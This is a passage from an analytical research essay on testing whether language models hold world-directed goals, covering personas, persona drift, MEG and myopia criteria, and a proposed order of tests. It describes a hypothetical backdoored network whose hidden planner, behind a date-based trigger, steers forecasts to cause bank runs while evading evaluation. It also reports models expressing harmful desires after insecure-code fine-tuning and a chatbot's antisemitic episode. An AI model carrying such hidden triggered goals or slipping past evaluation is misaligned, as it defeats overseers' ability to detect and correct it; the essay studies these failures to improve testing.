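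The preferences of the network's characters have to be compared with those in the corpus rather than with chance, because writers share some preferences too. porby accepts that a predictor of all humans might keep whatever goals every human holds, and so would not strictly be goal agnostic. If nearly every character in the corpus avoids death, so will nearly every character that an accurate network writes. A lean would count as the network's own preference if it went beyond the one in the corpus, in the same direction across unrelated characters. Whether to call a lean that matches the corpus "the network's" is a matter of description, but measurements can show whether there is an extra one.

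### How post-training settles on one character

Those tests suit a base model, which, unlike a chatbot, has no default character. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would for a person in a novel, but riskier to talk about the network that way. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

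Their proposal predicts that fine-tuning on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one set of experiments that they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but it was evidence of a malicious writer only when the prompts had not asked for it to be insecure. This result is hard to explain if a network simply acquires the habits it practises.

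*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines when the material for such characters forms. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a character trait, and adding it makes the model express the trait more. The researchers extracted vectors from checkpoints throughout pretraining and added them to the finished models. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the models after post-training. The researchers conclude that post-training brings out existing characters and mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses their traits. Their experiment shows that the directions survive, but it does not quite show that post-training adds nothing new, since a network could keep an old direction and also learn a new preference.

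*Open Character Training* (2025) trains assistants to have a chosen character, starting from a written list of principles and adding 12,000 transcripts in which the model reflects on its own character or talks with a copy of itself. It tests the assistant before and after training by repeatedly offering it pairs of traits, recording which it expresses, and converting the results into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. These scores are a usable measure of a character's preferences, but the preferences concern the assistant's manner. A consistent preference for sounding warm is about the assistant's own output, so it would not count against porby's claim unless it came with preferences about what happens to the people reading.

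### How firmly the character holds

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped directions corresponding to many types of character in several open-weight models. They found one direction, the Assistant axis, that tracks how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. Pushing activations towards the Assistant made models more helpful and harmless, while pushing them away made models more likely to identify as something else. Distance along the axis also predicted what they call persona drift, in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that its usual character would not show. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Assistant axis*, reports that limiting how far activations can move along the axis makes the character more stable.

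So the default is real, but it can lapse. For example, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions a brief period in which xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Characters that have nothing to do with the Assistant can also influence it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about humans, which gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. The Assistant still took on traits of human characters that it resembled. This supports the idea that a network treats the Assistant much like any other character. It also means that training that never mentions the Assistant can make an earlier check of its preferences out of date.

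### When a character's preferences become the system's

Suppose that post-training raises the share of the writer who always wins from 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent. With no prompt, the network now picks the winning move with a probability of 0.995, and its MEG towards winning is 0.66 nats. A rare character's preference has become the system's default behaviour. But a prompt that is 10,000 times more likely to come from a coin-flipper than from the writer who always wins would lower that writer's share to about 1 per cent and the MEG to 0.00005 nats. In this simple model, a strong enough prompt can always undo post-training, because post-training changes how likely each character is but removes none of them.

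porby suspects that real post-training, besides building in a helpful character's values, may remove some of the machinery behind other characters because the network no longer needs it. porby also takes jailbreaks and odd behaviour on unusual inputs as signs that the helpful character's values are not truly unconditional, though the character "clearly covers a lot of space".

porby's thermostat, which stops being goal agnostic once someone sets it, suggests how to judge this. Post-training sets the dial. If an assistant tries to keep its users healthy in nearly every conversation, it is hard to see why that preference should not count as the system's, even if the network came to have it by learning to write a character. The fact that a determined user can turn the dial does not change what the system does for everyone else. How far the preference is the system's own then depends on how wide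 a range of prompts it survives, which researchers can measure by scoring the same goal under ordinary requests, fiction, attempted jailbreaks and text that contains no assistant.

This does not settle whether the network has further goals behind the character. A network that only predicts what a caring assistant would write would answer all those prompts the same way as one that pretends to be caring, provided the pretence never slipped. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a 2026 forum analysis of three common alignment methods, finds that the effect of each depends on how much of the model's behaviour its character explains. If the character explains nearly all of it, shaping the character is close to shaping the system. Otherwise, good behaviour from the Assistant is weaker evidence about the rest of the system.

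Networks may begin to acquire a default character during pretraining, not only in post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical assistant as a random mix of characters inherited from pretraining, and proposes replacing the mix with a single well-defined character. Another model, guided by a written constitution, writes short first-person reflections on ordinary documents. The developers insert these into the pretraining text, each after a marker that later signals the assistant's turn. The network still learns only to predict fixed text, so its outputs cannot affect its score by changing the world. But whenever the marker appears, the most likely writer is already a character with stated values. Such a network could pass every test based on the consequences of its outputs and still finish pretraining with its default character partly set.

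## Comparing the verdicts on the same system

A network like that passes some of the formal criteria and fails others. The table below applies each criterion to four systems. The first three are a pretraining run on fixed text, the frozen base model it produces, and the same base model after a prompt that sets up a goal-seeking character. The fourth is a model post-trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its outputs, judged together with that training.

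"Satisfied" means the criterion reveals no sign of a world-directed preference, and "violated" means it reveals something that could be one. "Undefined" means the system lacks something the criterion requires, and "untested" means someone could apply the criterion but apparently nobody has. An asterisk marks results based on experiments.

| System | Incentive diagram | Intervention test | Consequence-invariance | MEG towards the world | Myopic objective | Myopic decision rule | Myopic computation | Internal search |
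|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run on fixed text | satisfied: no path through the world | satisfied: doesn't adapt to readers | satisfied: effects never rewarded | satisfied: score is 0 | satisfied: outputs can't change later text | undefined: no later effects to weigh | violated*: prepares for later tokens | satisfied: searches weights for low loss only |
| Frozen base model, no prompt | undefined: no score | satisfied: frozen weights can't adapt | satisfied: same training | untested: needs readers' reactions | satisfied: same training | untested: needs outputs with effects | violated*: same weights | untested: no thorough search |
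| Same model, prompted as a goal-seeking character | undefined: no score | untested: prompt could carry feedback | satisfied: same training | violated: 0.51 of 0.69 nats in a worked game | satisfied: same training | untested: answers may be the character's | violated*: same weights | untested: goal comes from the prompt |
| Model post-trained on outcomes | violated: path through raters or tools | violated: adapts to its effects | violated: effects rewarded | untested: no language model scored | violated: later results rewarded | untested: one unclear trial | violated*: plans rhymes | untested: no comparison of options seen |

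Only the four cells in the myopic computation column have experimental support, and that column is the least relevant to the claim. The first three cells rest on Wu and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and myopic training, and the fourth on Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhymes.

Another sixteen cells rest on argument, and some of the arguments are much stronger than others. For pretraining, the incentive diagram and MEG results follow from theorems if the text really is fixed. The character's MEG comes from arithmetic on an invented game. The consequence-invariance column uses Requirement 3.36, not the stricter Requirement 5.4. Bengio and colleagues describe the symmetry in Requirement 5.4 as a specification rather than a practical black-box test, because demonstrating a violation requires first finding a symmetry that moves the events in question.

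### Why the criteria disagree

The base model has the same weights at the end of pretraining and at the start of use, but the incentive diagram gives "satisfied" for the first and "undefined" for the second, because only the first system includes the training process. Of the other criteria, consequence-invariance depends only on how a model was produced, while MEG depends only on the finished policy and its surroundings. Suppose developers put one of two identical base models through a round of reinforcement learning on outcomes, but every update is too small to change a weight. The two models still behave identically and have the same MEG for every target, but only the one that skipped this training meets Requirement 3.36.

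Researchers can apply the intervention test on either side of the boundary, as in the thermostat example. In a related criticism, Kenton and colleagues point out that Flint's definition of an optimising system doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is its environment.

The criteria also differ in whether they use a system's actual behaviour or what would happen if the world were different. MEG is computed from how a system behaves in its present surroundings. The intervention test depends on how the system would behave in other surroundings, and the incentive diagram on what an optimal policy would lose if its decision stopped affecting a variable. In an appendix comparing MEG with the intervention test, MacDermott and colleagues name MEG's reliance on behaviour in the present surroundings as its primary drawback, since a score may not hold once those surroundings change.

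The same appendix illustrates their objection to labelling mechanisms by hand. One can draw the causal model of the mouse and the cheese with or without mechanism nodes. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the drawing with mechanism nodes, while MEG is the same for both. The objection is fair, but it is weaker when a situation repeats and the repetition suggests which nodes are mechanisms.

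A third disagreement is over which utilities to allow. The intervention test classifies pretraining as an agent whose utility is its training score. The table still lists "satisfied" because that score depends only on how well the outputs match existing text. MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to exclude utilities that would fit any behaviour. One is to leave the system's own actions out of the target variables, as they do, and the other is to penalise complicated utilities, as Orseau and colleagues do and as porby's footnote on simplicity implies. These can give different results. If a model always answers in rhyme, the habit adds nothing to its MEG when the text isn't a target variable. Under a complexity penalty, "write rhymes" is a short description that fits well, so the model counts as pursuing a goal, though that goal isn't a preference about the world.

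Kenton and colleagues' algorithm is designed to identify which variable in the graph is the utility, such as getting the cheese, whereas MacDermott and colleagues add a hypothetical utility to the graph and measure how well it predicts the system's choices. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm could therefore reveal a goal nobody had guessed, as long as someone had included the right variable in the graph.

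Finally, some criteria examine behaviour and others examine computation. The memoriser and the steering searcher both publish a forecast of 0, so MEG can't distinguish them in that setting, even though only the searcher compares options. MacDermott and colleagues accept that reading a network's algorithm could identify its targets more reliably than observing its behaviour, especially when conditions change, but they consider such methods too immature for now. They hope to combine the two approaches by computing MEG for utilities that depend on a network's hidden states. Combining them would not remove a difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard find in both, which is telling a goal apart from a more specific version of it.

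Published comparisons appear to cover only a few criteria at a time, and most are by people proposing one of them. MacDermott and colleagues call their own method straightforward to implement and the intervention test theoretical. This contrast holds for small grids.

### A forecaster stuck at 1

Suppose a fault makes a forecaster publish 1 regardless of what it reads. With the same four possible forecasts as before and a run rate of 0.1 + 0.8q, its MEG towards a bank run is 1.39 nats, the maximum, although, like Kenton and colleagues' rock, it is optimal only by accident.

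Now suppose that depositors start doing the opposite of what the newspaper suggests, so that the run rate becomes 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 1 now produces a run rate of 0.1, and a forecast of 0 produces 0.9. The table compares the stuck forecaster with two others that also published 1 before the change. The run-seeking forecaster chooses whichever forecast causes the most runs. The steering forecaster, as before, minimises its squared error. Both learn about the change.

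| Forecaster | Forecast before | Forecast after | Run rate after | Signed MEG before | Signed MEG after | MEG over both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Run-seeking | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Steering | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 | −0.01 | 0.25 |

The steering forecaster moves to 0.5 because its expected penalty is now 0.9 − 2.6q + 2.6q², which is lowest there.

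Without the sign, the stuck forecaster's MEG would be 1.39 in both conditions, because it goes from the best possible at causing runs to the worst. The last column treats the two conditions as one problem in which each arises half the time and the forecaster knows which one it faces. Any forecast that never changes then leads to a run half the time on average, as does choosing at random, so the stuck forecaster scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues leave the use of MEG under interventions to future work, but using it that way removes the false alarm in this example. The steering forecaster's 0.25 comes from the original condition, where frequent runs happened to make its forecasts accurate.

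Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can detect a decision only if the available interventions change the system's best choice and the system can respond to them. If depositors had only become less responsive, with a run rate of 0.1 + 0.4q, the run-seeking forecaster would still have published 1, just like the stuck one.

The stuck forecaster gets a mixed result on consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives the same answer to every question is invariant. But a forecaster stuck at 1 for "run" gives the same answer to both questions only if it also assigns 1 to "no run". If it assigns "no run" the sensible probability of 0, swapping the two events changes its answers, so the finished model fails the criterion. Its training may still meet Requirement 3.36, since training doesn't reward causing runs if nobody selected the fault for its effects.

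### A goal that training never exposes

The tests can also miss a real goal, as in a hypothetical network with three parts: a predictor, a planner and a switch. The predictor gives accurate probabilities for the next word. The planner works out how depositors would react to each possible forecast and picks the one most likely to cause a bank run. The switch passes on the predictor's output unless the text contains a date later than anything in the training corpus and a statement that a newspaper will print the forecast, in which case it passes on the planner's choice.

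The switch never opens on the corpus, so the network has the same loss as the predictor alone. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, and the planner has no effect on it, so training neither rewards nor corrects the planner. The network is a version of porby's machine that joins InertBot to DevilBot, except that the dangerous setting never appears in the training data.

This network passes the incentive diagram, Requirement 3.36 and, during pretraining, MEG, for the same reasons as any other network trained on fixed text.

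The result of testing the system in use depends on the prompts. If one prompt in a million opens the switch, a judge who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the planner act. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three million prompts. An intervention test has the same limitation, because the network would respond to a change in depositors' behaviour only on prompts that open the switch.

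Whether inspecting the system's internals would help depends on where the switch is. If it comes after the planner, the planner runs on every input, and a probe might find estimates of the run rate that vary between candidate forecasts. If it comes before the planner, the planner is inactive on ordinary text. Its weights are still there, but a probe of the activations would find nothing from it.

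Somebody would have to build this network by hand, and the example doesn't show that training would produce one. Bengio and colleagues' safety bound counts such a network as dangerous if the planner can get past the guardrail. In an appendix, they assume that training can change the share of dangerous predictors at a given loss only through features it responds to, such as gradients and remaining errors. On the corpus, a completely hidden planner has the same gradients as a harmless twin, so training can neither make it more common nor remove it. Many developers also use weight decay, which would gradually erode the planner by shrinking weights that do nothing to reduce the loss.

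A partly exposed planner is more worrying. A network that predicts chess players or politicians may benefit from a part that searches for good moves, as Leela's network perhaps does. Training would then strengthen the search because searching lowers the loss. Only the search's target on unfamiliar text would remain unexposed, as with an agent that has only ever seen red doors. Bengio and colleagues' bound is weakest when something useful for prediction is also correlated with danger.

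To check for this, they propose testing whether, among networks with similar losses, gradients, remaining errors and other features available to the training process predict which networks behave dangerously in a stand-in task. Accurate predictions would undermine the argument that training has no tendency to favour dangerous networks.

Bengio and colleagues also require training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm, including how releasing an answer would change the risk. If 1 per cent of training questions concerned the bank, and the planner answered 0.1 when the correct probability was 0.9, the average loss would rise by about 0.018 nats and training would start to correct the error. But the safeguard works only if those questions open the switch. A switch that depends on dates after the end of the corpus would stay closed unless the developers also trained on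 questions with invented future dates.

### An order for the tests

Before testing, a judge has to decide whether the claim is about the base model or the finished chatbot, and what range of prompts the model will face. It then makes sense to run the easier tests first and use their results to choose targets for the ones that take more work.

1. *Examine the training record.* List every signal that changed the weights or selected one version over another, including the choice of checkpoints and recipes, and draw the incentive diagram from that list. Include what any frozen reward model learned from. If a signal depended on the effects of the model's outputs, the model may have learned to pursue those effects, though this alone doesn't show that it did. If no signal did, any preference must have come from the text, by accident or from deliberate tampering.

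2. *Measure MEG.* Start with the effects that training rewarded, then try others that would matter, such as readers' money or the model's continued operation. Leave the output and the prompt out of the target variables. A judge can estimate the score from a log of the model's choices, but will probably need simulated readers to supply the reactions to choices it didn't make.

3. *Reverse the influence behind each high score.* Make sure the model has a way to learn about the reversal, and check that it has noticed by asking it to predict the new reactions. If it knows about the change and carries on as before, the score was probably an accident, as with the stuck forecaster. If it changes its outputs so as to keep getting the same result, it is pursuing that result, at least under this prompt. Then freeze the outcome at its current rate, as in the earlier test on the bank, because a model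 that only wants predictable outcomes may have a low MEG towards any particular one.

4. *Change the character.* Repeat the test with no prompt and with several unrelated characters. As before, the evidence against the network is a lean that they all share and that goes beyond the one in the corpus.

5. *Test the decision rule for myopia.* This is useful only for a preference that has survived so far, to find out how far ahead it reaches.

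6. *Search for hidden triggers and look inside the network.* Try to find prompts that suddenly change its behaviour, and look for internal estimates of consequences that vary from one candidate output to another. Finding a planner like the one behind the switch would refute the claim. Finding nothing would support it only slightly.

We can leave out the test for myopic computation, because every model in the table would fail it and the failure would mean little. An outsider who can't see the training record has to start with MEG and has much less reason to trust a low score.

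The best support for the claim would be a clean training record at every stage that shaped the weights, together with low MEG on a wide range of targets. Any high scores should disappear when the influence is reversed or the character changes, and a serious search for triggers should find none. None of these results is enough alone, because each has a counterexample. The network with the hidden planner has a clean record, a steering forecaster that alternates between 0 and 1 has low MEG towards runs, and any frozen network passes the intervention test if nothing in its prompt reveals the change.

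Even the full combination would leave a gap. If three million random prompts revealed no trigger, the judge could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in a million similar prompts contain one. porby's rarity condition requires dangerous behaviour to be far less likely than that. No feasible number of prompts could establish this, so the case also needs an argument about what training tends to produce, such as Bengio and colleagues' or porby's own. The claim is easier to refute, because a world-directed preference that survives both the reversal and the change of character would be enough, however clean the training record.
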